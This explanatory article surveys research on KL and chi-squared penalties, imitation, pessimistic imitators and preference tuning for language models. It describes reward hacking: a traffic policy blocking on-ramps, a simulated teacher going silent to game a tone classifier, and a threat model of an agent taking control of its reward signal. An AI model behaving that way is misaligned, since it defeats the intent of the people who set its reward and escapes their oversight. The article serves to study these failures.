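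This is reassuring about these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also note that even if there are exploits that require little drift from the original model, ordinary training with a penalty might not find them. They consider a fixed cap on the KL divergence more dangerous, because a policy with a few extreme exploits can then gain more by making them more extreme than by improving its other responses.

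Confining the reward to a fixed range removes the problem but can create another. A trading program trained this way would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Chi-squared penalties

Two groups have proposed replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ( π(y) / π_ref(y) − 1 )

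The table compares three limits, each just loose enough to permit sampling from the top 1% of the reference policy's responses.

| Limit | Highest probability of the one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% |
| No response more than 100 times as likely | 0.01% |

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a chi-squared penalty from the assumption that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy normally produces. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people drive them. A policy that maximized average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway moved freely and cars on the ramps never arrived. Human drivers almost never do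 this, so the correlation in normal driving is no evidence that average speed is still a good proxy when the ramps are blocked.

If the correlation is ρ, they proved that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. Suppose that ρ is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1. A proxy gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. With ρ at 0.3, the proxy gain would have to exceed 0.95 to guarantee any improvement, and the largest gain possible at that distance is 1. The theorem also excludes anything the reference policy never does. Designers need a rough value of ρ to set the strength of the penalty, and they can get one only by measuring the true reward on a sample of ordinary behavior.

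For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy reaches each situation, not just the actions it chooses there. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward counted the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that answers a single prompt takes only one step, so the two comparisons give the same result.

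The tests of the penalties covered five environments. In the chatbot task, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better.

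In diabetes care, whether the penalty compared situations as well as actions mattered far more than which divergence it used. The chi-squared penalty on situations and actions achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, and the matching KL penalty achieved 81%. Neither penalty improved on the reference policy when applied to actions alone. In a simulation of pandemic policy, even the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. The main practical advantage of chi-squared penalties is probably that they tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

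Huang and colleagues apply the idea to training directly on comparisons. Their method combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty and changes one line of the usual algorithm. For rewards between 0 and R, a KL penalty lets a response become up to exp(R/β) times as likely, while the combined penalty lowers this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. If R is 1, β is 0.1, and the reward model mistakenly gives the one-in-a-million disaster a reward of 1 and everything else 0, the disaster occurs in about 2% of responses under the KL penalty and about nine per million under the combined penalty.

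Huang and colleagues proved that the resulting policy competes with any policy that the data cover well. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the average probability ratio, the same kind of coverage number as in the clinic. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy, that rewards are bounded and that people's choices follow a standard formula based on the difference in reward. They also proved that no method can offer this guarantee for preferences that don't follow such a formula, like circular ones.

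The proof also requires that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and projects often don't meet this condition. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, collected summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, people and several other sources. As in the clinic, the penalty can then discourage a choice that has plenty of evidence behind it.

The stronger penalty limits good responses as much as bad ones. If the original model's one-in-a-million response is a correct answer, and the reward model rightly gives it a reward of 1, the combined penalty still keeps its probability to about nine in a million. With the KL penalty, its probability would reach 2%, and further training could raise it more.

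## A simulated teacher: an imitated policy that rules out too little

A KL penalty keeps a chatbot close to its original model, but developers trust that model only because it imitates text that people wrote. They want the chatbot to stay close to what people would write. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitation does not guarantee this, and that more data barely helps.

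The imitated robot policies were too certain in situations without data. A more careful imitator spreads its probability over more actions in such situations, including some that the people it imitates would never take. This let the robots explore, but if the reward is flawed, it also lets training make such an action common with little penalty.

### Close to the imitation, far from the person

Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button. An imitator that has observed the person for a while still gives pressing the button a probability of 1%, because the observations don't rule it out. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A new policy that also presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because the person never presses it.

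Cohen and colleagues make the same point with a coin that never lands heads. The two small divergences can be arbitrarily small, and the third is still infinite. This can happen because KL divergences don't obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances means that two towns each within a mile of a third are at most two miles apart.

Training an imitator reduces the divergence from the person to the imitator, which hardly penalizes the imitator for allowing actions the person never takes. The KL penalty then measures how far the new policy is from the imitator, which is a poor measure of how far it is from the person. A policy that presses the button half the time is only 1.6 nats from the imitator.

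### Why more data barely helps

As the imitator sees more of the person's behavior, the unwanted 1% disappears in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues proved that some of it has to remain in unprecedented ones.

The proof uses an idealized imitator, Solomonoff induction, which predicts the person's next action by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that could be generating the person's actions. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^−L, so simpler explanations start with more weight. Each new action multiplies a program's weight by the probability that the program gave to that action.

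Now take an event E that has never happened, such as the first opportunity to email the White House. The argument has six steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the person. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, then searches for a policy with a high reward and follows it.
2. The variant is longer than the original by at most Δ bits. The extra code describes E, the reward, the level of reward to aim for and the search.
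3. The variant's starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
4. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes this ratio.
5. The same holds for every program, so when E happens, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator gives the reward-seeking behavior at least that much probability.
6. A policy that switches entirely to this behavior makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does. Its KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at most Δ · ln 2 nats.

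(The published theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which makes its limit about twice as large.)

If the extra code took 30 bits, the imitator would assign the behavior a probability of about one in a billion. Switching to it would use at most 21 nats in total, however long the policy then ran. Cohen and colleagues call the code for the search small but do not give its size. Five hundred characters of uncompressed code take 4,000 bits, which would raise the limit to nearly 2,800 nats. That is still well below the 10,000 nats that an allowance of 0.01 nats per token would permit over a million tokens.

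The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data matters only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. This effect is extremely weak, because reaching a given time step for the first time is itself an unprecedented event, and some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of a billion, have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

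Such an event also doesn't need to happen early. A policy can copy the imitator, using none of its KL allowance, until the event happens, and then use the whole allowance at once.

The result matters most if very high reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently secure the maximum reward only by taking control of its reward signal from people. A KL limit might permit this even if none of the people the agent imitates would ever do it. The theorem proves that such a policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it.

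The imitator alone would almost never act this way, because it gives the behavior so little probability. The danger comes from adding an optimizer that looks for high reward. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence can make matters worse. Total variation distance adds up the differences between two policies' probabilities, so a limit on it lets a policy move a little probability to the action with the highest reward, even if people never take that action. Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the reference policy imitates people perfectly. A KL limit never permits an action that the reference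 policy rules out.

### The teacher who stopped talking

To look for the effect in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues simulated a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mistral's open model Mixtral generated the student's lines. The teacher was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with the same Mixtral model as its reference. A small classifier rated the tone of each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and that rating was the teacher's reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

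The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but could not find a strength that worked. Once the teacher discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the teacher from learning anything. They therefore built a network that holds the KL divergence for the whole conversation within a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three teachers with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

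The teachers learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and the classifier rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. Silent exchanges are also short, so more of them fit in the same number of tokens. If an ordinary exchange takes 64 tokens and a silent one takes eight, 256 tokens can hold four ordinary exchanges, which earn at most 4 in total, or 32 silent ones, which earn 16.

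Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies, because Mixtral rarely predicts that a teacher will answer with silence. After several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. The 20-nat teacher had enough budget to make the silence reliable and also to switch from double to single spacing, which fit even more replies into the conversation. The 10-nat teacher used nearly its whole budget on the switch to silence and went silent only some of the time.

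GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first teacher in each pair.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against untrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against untrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The larger budget therefore made the conversations worse and simpler, even though the reward was a plausible sign of good teaching in ordinary conversations. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why over-optimization appears even after moderate drift.

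A budget of 10 nats can make a behavior nearly certain if the reference policy produces it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the simulated teacher stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but moved more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates. They did not count such conversations in the training data, so this is a judgment. Internet text also includes garbled transcripts with missing lines, so silence may be more common in the data than among real teachers.

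### Total drift and drift per token

The researchers also trained the teachers on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the average drift per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat teacher and rose for the 20-nat teacher, although the longer conversations should have seemed more normal if drift per token determined how strange a policy looks. Switching to silence uses budget only once, so a longer conversation just gives the teacher more time to stay silent.

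Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about the total KL divergence. A seemingly small divergence of 0.04 nats per token adds up to about 20 nats over 512 tokens, which is enough to allow this switch.

The experiment shows that an imitator can leave too much probability on a simple behavior, and that training can find and amplify that behavior. It does not test the theory's claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are optimal. Silence was probably the best strategy here, but it would be simple under any reward. The experiment also did not involve waiting for an unprecedented event, and Cohen and colleagues write that current models and training methods were too weak to show the full failure.

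### Taking the lowest plausible probability

To fix this, they replace the average prediction with a pessimistic one, using an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed for other purposes (*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, 2021). This imitator keeps every model of the person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

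Suppose three models of a person are equally plausible:

| | Action X | Action Y | Action Z | Ask the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 60% | 40% | 0% | – |
| Model 3 | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Average | 60% | 33% | 7% | never |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

If the person never takes action Z, the average still gives it a probability of 7%, so a policy that always takes Z has a KL divergence of only 2.7 nats from the average. The pessimistic imitator gives Z a probability of zero, so any policy that sometimes takes Z has an infinite KL divergence from it.

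The imitator ranks its models by weight and treats a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious. If the true model of the person starts with weight w, it stays among the plausible models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

As long as the true model is in the set, the lowest probability for any action can't exceed the person's own. The KL divergence divides by the reference probability, so a lower reference can only increase it. Therefore

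KL(π, pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π, person)

for every policy π. A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within 10 nats of the person, which is the guarantee that the ordinary imitator could not give.

This makes the imitation match the person. But even with a perfect copy, the method rules out only what people never do, and a KL limit does little to keep a rare disaster rare.

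Because 20% of the probability is missing, even a policy that matches the imitator's relative probabilities for X and Y has a KL divergence from it of 0.22 nats on a single decision. When the models disagree completely, no policy can act and stay within a finite limit on that divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the policy decline to act and, ideally, ask the person instead.

### How often it asks

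*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* proves that asking becomes rare. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, then over an unlimited number of steps the expected sum of θ³ is at most

A · α^−3 · (24/w + 12)

where A is the number of actions. Because the sum is finite, θ must shrink toward zero. The imitator may still ask without end. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop entirely.

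In a toy example, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and a client quits after seeing strong evidence that someone is choosing the features with the wrong probabilities. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which involved a request, it asked the agent 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

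The theorem's bound is far looser. With α = 10^−14, as in this example, and equal starting weights for all the models, it limits the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The low number of questions is therefore an experimental result, on a problem where one of the models was exactly right.

A second guarantee is that anything very unlikely to happen over the whole course of events with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the bound on its probability falls only with a power of the logarithm of the original probability. Unlike most earlier work on imitation, this result does not assume that the environment can restart after a mistake.

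When Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had a practical version of this imitator for language models. The ideal version has to track every plausible program, which is intractable. Ordinary training produces a single model trained to predict well on average, not a collection of all the models that fit the data. An ensemble of networks might approximate that collection, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. A missing model can leave the minimum too high for a catastrophic action.

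The proof also requires the true model of the person to be among the candidates, which is unrealistic. Designers must choose α without knowing how much weight the true model started with. Cohen and colleagues add that keeping a policy close to human behavior may limit how far it can surpass human ability.

### Learning from a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) introduced the idea of combining pessimism with a human mentor the agent can ask. The agent is uncertain about both the world and the mentor. It collects the most probable models of the world until they account for, say, 95% of its belief, then plans for the highest reward in the worst of them. It also estimates the reward the mentor would get, using a randomly drawn model of the world and of the mentor, and hands over control if that looks sufficiently better than its own plan.

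Cohen and Hutter proved that such an agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability of asking falls to zero. With enough pessimism, it also probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if its designers could not have described the event in advance. The mentor may still cause such an event. Like the later imitator, the agent takes too much computation to run.

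Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a simpler test for when to ask. They start with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to Heaven (high reward forever) and the other to Hell (low reward forever). No agent can solve this alone, because trying the wrong action even once can't be undone. Some earlier guarantees avoid the problem by judging an agent only on what is still achievable, so an agent that has entered Hell counts as successful. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same point.

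Their agent chooses a tentative action and looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one within a set distance, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it. This works if an action the mentor takes in one situation has similar effects in nearby ones. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), dealt only with avoiding disasters, while the newer one also guarantees that the average reward approaches the mentor's.

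Over T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The number rises because the agent has to ask at least once in every region of possible situations, and each added dimension multiplies the number of regions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because it needs a perfect measure of similarity. They suggest starting with existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions.

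*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that already runs on existing models, but it declines to answer instead of asking. The method uses several models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that response, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. After R rejections, it gives no answer. If s is 2, and two of three models assign a response a one-in-a-million chance while the third assigns it 10%, the method accepts that response about three of every 100,000 times it is drawn. The risk of an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

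*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tests consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would leak a number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. With one attempt it gave no answer for 37% of the prompts, and with four attempts it always answered. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. Separately trained language models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, in which case the method almost always abstains. The paper also reports that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the protection, and it proposes excluding models that look unsafe for a given task.

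### Asking and copying

Where evidence is missing, baseline bootstrapping copies the existing policy, which works only if someone knows that policy's probabilities. The pessimistic imitator instead asks the person it imitates what to do. This gives it the person's actual choice rather than a guess, and adds a record where there was none.

A system can copy existing behavior without anyone's help while it runs, but to ask, it needs someone who is available, quick enough and competent in the situation at hand. Competence is the hardest of these conditions to meet in an unprecedented situation, where the person has no track record either.

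Neither response is enough by itself to establish whether the existing policy is right. Plaut and colleagues' agent never observes its reward, so it learns what the mentor would do but not how well that works. If the clinic's doctors are wrong to prefer treatment A, asking them will produce more records of A. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent does observe rewards, so it can outperform its mentor, but its pessimism discourages it from trying anything new on its own.

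Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy showing that, in an environment with finitely many situations, a learner can approach the best possible reward even with a flawed mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. If treatment B is better, doctors who give it to 1% of their patients would meet the second requirement, but doctors who never give it would not, however often the learner asks them.

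## Preference tuning: how the starting model's leanings carry over

The silent teacher shows what can happen when training amplifies something the reference policy rarely does. With everyday answers, the problem is more often that training changes too little. A language model learns from text in which some opinions and phrasings are far more common than others, and a KL penalty preserves part of that imbalance even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

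### The odds between two answers

As in the clinic, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Dividing this expression for one answer by the same expression for another gives the odds between them:

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

The tuned model's odds are therefore the reference's odds times a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

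Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, and 70% of people prefer "tea" to "coffee". A standard reward model expresses this as a reward gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds of tea by 70/30, or 2.33. If the reference model suggests tea only 10% of the time, the odds rise from 1:9 to 2.33:9, so the tuned model suggests tea 21% of the time. The table shows how often the tuned model suggests tea for other starting points and penalties.

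| Tea's share under the reference | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 15% | 98% |
| 10% | 21% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | 94% | 99.98% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.3% | 99.998% |

No single β gives 70% in every row. In the last row, no β does, because the starting share is already above 70% and a favorable reward can only raise it. With β at 0.1, the reference model hardly affects the result, but the tuned model almost never chooses coffee, even though 30% of people prefer it.

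If the reference favors the worse answer by 99 to 1, the factor must exceed 99 to reverse the ranking, so the reward gap must exceed β · ln 99, or about 4.6β. With β = 1, an answer that 99% of people prefer would only become as likely as the worse one. With β = 0.1, a preference of about 61% would be enough for that.

The odds between two whole texts can be far more extreme. If one reply has 20 more tokens than another, and the model gives each extra token a probability of one half, those tokens alone make the longer reply about a million times less likely.

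### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this distortion an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model is perfect. When the reference model gives one of two answers almost no probability, the tuned model practically ignores a minority preference, an extreme form of the bias that they call preference collapse.

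They drew pairs of responses from two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For many pairs, the reference model put nearly all of its probability on one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length explain part of this. But a model can express an opinion in thousands of wordings, so it may express two opinions equally often even if a particular text stating one is a million times more likely than a particular text stating the other. The measurements therefore don't show how often minority opinions vanish from a model's answers.

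The bias remains when another f-divergence, such as the chi-squared divergence, replaces the KL divergence. The optimum still multiplies each reference probability by a number that depends on the answer's reward. If people like two answers equally, both get the same multiplier, so reference odds of 99 to 1 between them don't change. *SAGE* (2026) applies the KL formula to problems with checkable answers, where every correct solution earns the same reward. If the reference model uses one correct method nine times as often as another, the ideal tuned model does too.

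Dropping the penalty and maximizing reward alone would be worse for minorities. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two groups of people who want different answers, one group slightly larger than the other. A policy that maximizes reward always gives the larger group's answer, however small the difference in size. With a balanced reference policy and a suitable penalty, the trained policy would sometimes give each answer.

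Kim and colleagues propose choosing answers roughly in proportion to the number of people who rank each one first. Comparisons of two answers at a time can't recover the exact proportions, because populations with different favorites can produce identical results. Their method works out which proportions are consistent with the comparisons and builds a policy from those.

### Matching preferences instead of the reference

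Xiao and colleagues want the tuned model to give each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so that a 70% preference for tea produces tea 70% of the time. They achieve this in theory by replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y). The model then maximizes

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − ln π(y) ]

This is the KL objective with β = 1 and every reference probability replaced by 1, so the same derivation gives an optimum proportional to exp(r(y)). The bonus averages to the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Xiao and colleagues proved that no other bonus based on an answer's probability gives this optimum for every reward, apart from versions with extra terms that don't affect the optimum.

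The method failed when applied to all possible text. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step) rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose less, from 5.5 to 7.2, but one of its outputs repeated the word "thank" over and over. The method probably failed because almost all possible strings of tokens are nonsense. The reward model never learned to rate them, and without a reference policy nothing else rules them out.

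The researchers therefore kept the reference model as a filter. The tuned model gets the entropy bonus where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty where it is below. To test this version, they measured how far the tuned model's odds between pairs of responses diverged from the reward model's preferences. The divergence fell 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68).

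The gain depended heavily on the settings. The Llama result is for β = 1, where the KL-trained model had barely moved from its reference. At β = 0.1, the best threshold reduced the divergence by only 13%. The Llama setting with the 29% gain also more than doubled the average reply length and raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6. Although the bonus is meant to spread probability more widely, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the replies became less varied. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method concentrates on text above the threshold.

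### When the leanings are worth keeping

One reason to keep a reference policy, as the nonsense text shows, is that it contains most of what the model knows about language. It may also contain knowledge that people's votes lack. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about the misconception but not repeat it in half of its answers. Xiao and colleagues accept this point and aim to match preferences only for prompts without a single correct answer.

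The odds formula also has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. Suppose one of two answers is correct, the prior gives it 10%, and each labeler picks the correct answer 70% of the time. After one vote in its favor, Bayes' rule gives it 21%, the same as the penalty with β = 1. After ten votes split seven to three, Bayes' rule gives it 77%, and after 100 votes split 70 to 30, practically 100%. If the estimated preference stays at 70%, the penalty leaves the answer at 21% in all three cases because, as in the clinic, the result does not depend on the amount of evidence.

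How useful the starting model's knowledge is varies by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a KL penalty with replay, which rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, in a small language model trained on problems with checkable solutions. On a task called PantryPlan, the original model's solutions were already varied, with a diversity score of 0.91. The score was 0.93 with a strong penalty but fell to 0.56 with replay. The penalized model also solved slightly more problems within eight attempts, 82.5% against 79.7%. On a mathematical task, the same penalty gave more diversity than replay, but the model solved only 21% of the problems, compared with 82% with replay.

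### Training directly on comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for the best policy to simplify training. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(y) = β · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · ln Z

where Z is the same for every answer to a prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward for every answer, apart from that constant, which cancels when two rewards are compared. DPO adjusts the language model until these implied rewards predict the recorded choices. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimizes the loss

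−ln σ( β · [ ln( π(w)/π(l) ) − ln( π_ref(w)/π_ref(l) ) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a reward difference into a probability. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO worked at least as well as reinforcement learning for controlling sentiment, summarizing and answering in dialogue.

The loss depends on how far the odds have moved from the reference, not on whether the better answer is now more likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference favors the worse answer by 99 to 1. Training starts at the reference, so the odds have not yet moved and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

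| Odds in favor of the worse answer | Better answer's share of the two | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 1% | 0.693 |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 0.585 |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 0.517 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.490 |

If the reference model favors the worse answer by 99 to 1, the ranking flips only when the loss falls from about 0.69 to below −ln σ(0.1 · ln 99), or about 0.49. More than half of that fall happens while the worse answer is still ten times as likely. If the reference favors the better answer by 99 to 1, the loss could rise to 0.95 before the ranking became wrong. Longer texts make correction harder because the reference's odds can be more extreme. If they are e⁵⁰ to 1 against the better answer, the loss must fall to 0.007.

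Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, proved this threshold and measured the ranking accuracy of tuned models, which is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They also calculated the accuracy each model would reach if training found the exact optimum with perfect data. The table gives the median of this ideal accuracy over a range of β.

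| Model | Measured | Ideal | Measured, adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The unadjusted figures fall below 50% partly because people tend to prefer longer answers, which have lower probabilities. But even with the adjustment, the models do little better than chance.

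Chen and colleagues then trained three models with DPO on a standard set of comparisons. The loss fell steadily, mostly because the models grew more confident about pairs they already ranked correctly. When the loss on new examples was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings.

The high ideal accuracies suggest that a KL penalty at its optimum would leave few of these errors in place, but training stops long before that point. The reference term also contributes to the errors that remain, because at the start of training it makes DPO give every pair equal weight, however badly the reference model ranks it. Without the reference term, a pair that the model ranked wrong by 99 to 1 would get about 1.6 times as much weight as a pair it ranked right by the same odds (with β at 0.1).

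To test the effect of this term, Chen and colleagues trained nine versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, varying the term's strength from zero to twice the normal value. They used GPT-4 to compare the quality of the responses. While a model's weights stayed near the starting point, its rankings and responses improved together. Further away, the rankings kept improving but the responses got worse. The researchers suspect that pushing the rankings too far damages the writing ability gained in original training. They do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, since a model could rank answers perfectly and still write badly.

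### The penalty and the starting weights

The reference policy is usually also the model from which training starts, so an inherited trait can survive either because the penalty keeps the model close to the reference or because training began there. The penalty changes the optimum that training moves toward, so its influence remains however long training lasts. The starting weights affect only the path to that optimum, so their influence should fade with enough informative data.

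Some traits persist even when training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to one described as having a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned two language models to imitate example answers, without a reference policy, training each on its own instruction data and on the other's. The resulting models had more similar patterns of bias when they started from the same model than when they were fine-tuned on the same data. Most of this training adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may favor persistence, but fully fine-tuned versions of two other models supported the result.

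In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) tested models tuned with DPO for bias against transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. They gave the models openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and" and used a classifier to count negative continuations. The table shows how much higher the share of negative continuations was for these groups than for men and women, in percentage points.

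| Model | Original | DPO from the original | Fine-tuned on example answers | DPO from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 12.3 | 13.1 |

DPO from the original model clearly reduced the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. Starting from a fine-tuned model gave a larger gap in every case. All versions used a β of 0.1, and this penalty did not stop the bias from growing. The experiment can't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the reference, because the two changed together.

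In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating them. They asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on example answers set the models' positions early. With one data set, neutral answers about immigration became 38 percentage points more common, mostly within the first tenth of training. Later tuning on two popular sets of comparisons changed the models' positions much less, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 points.

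Much of this stability comes from the data. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. Training on standard comparisons therefore has more opportunity to change a model's style than its opinions.

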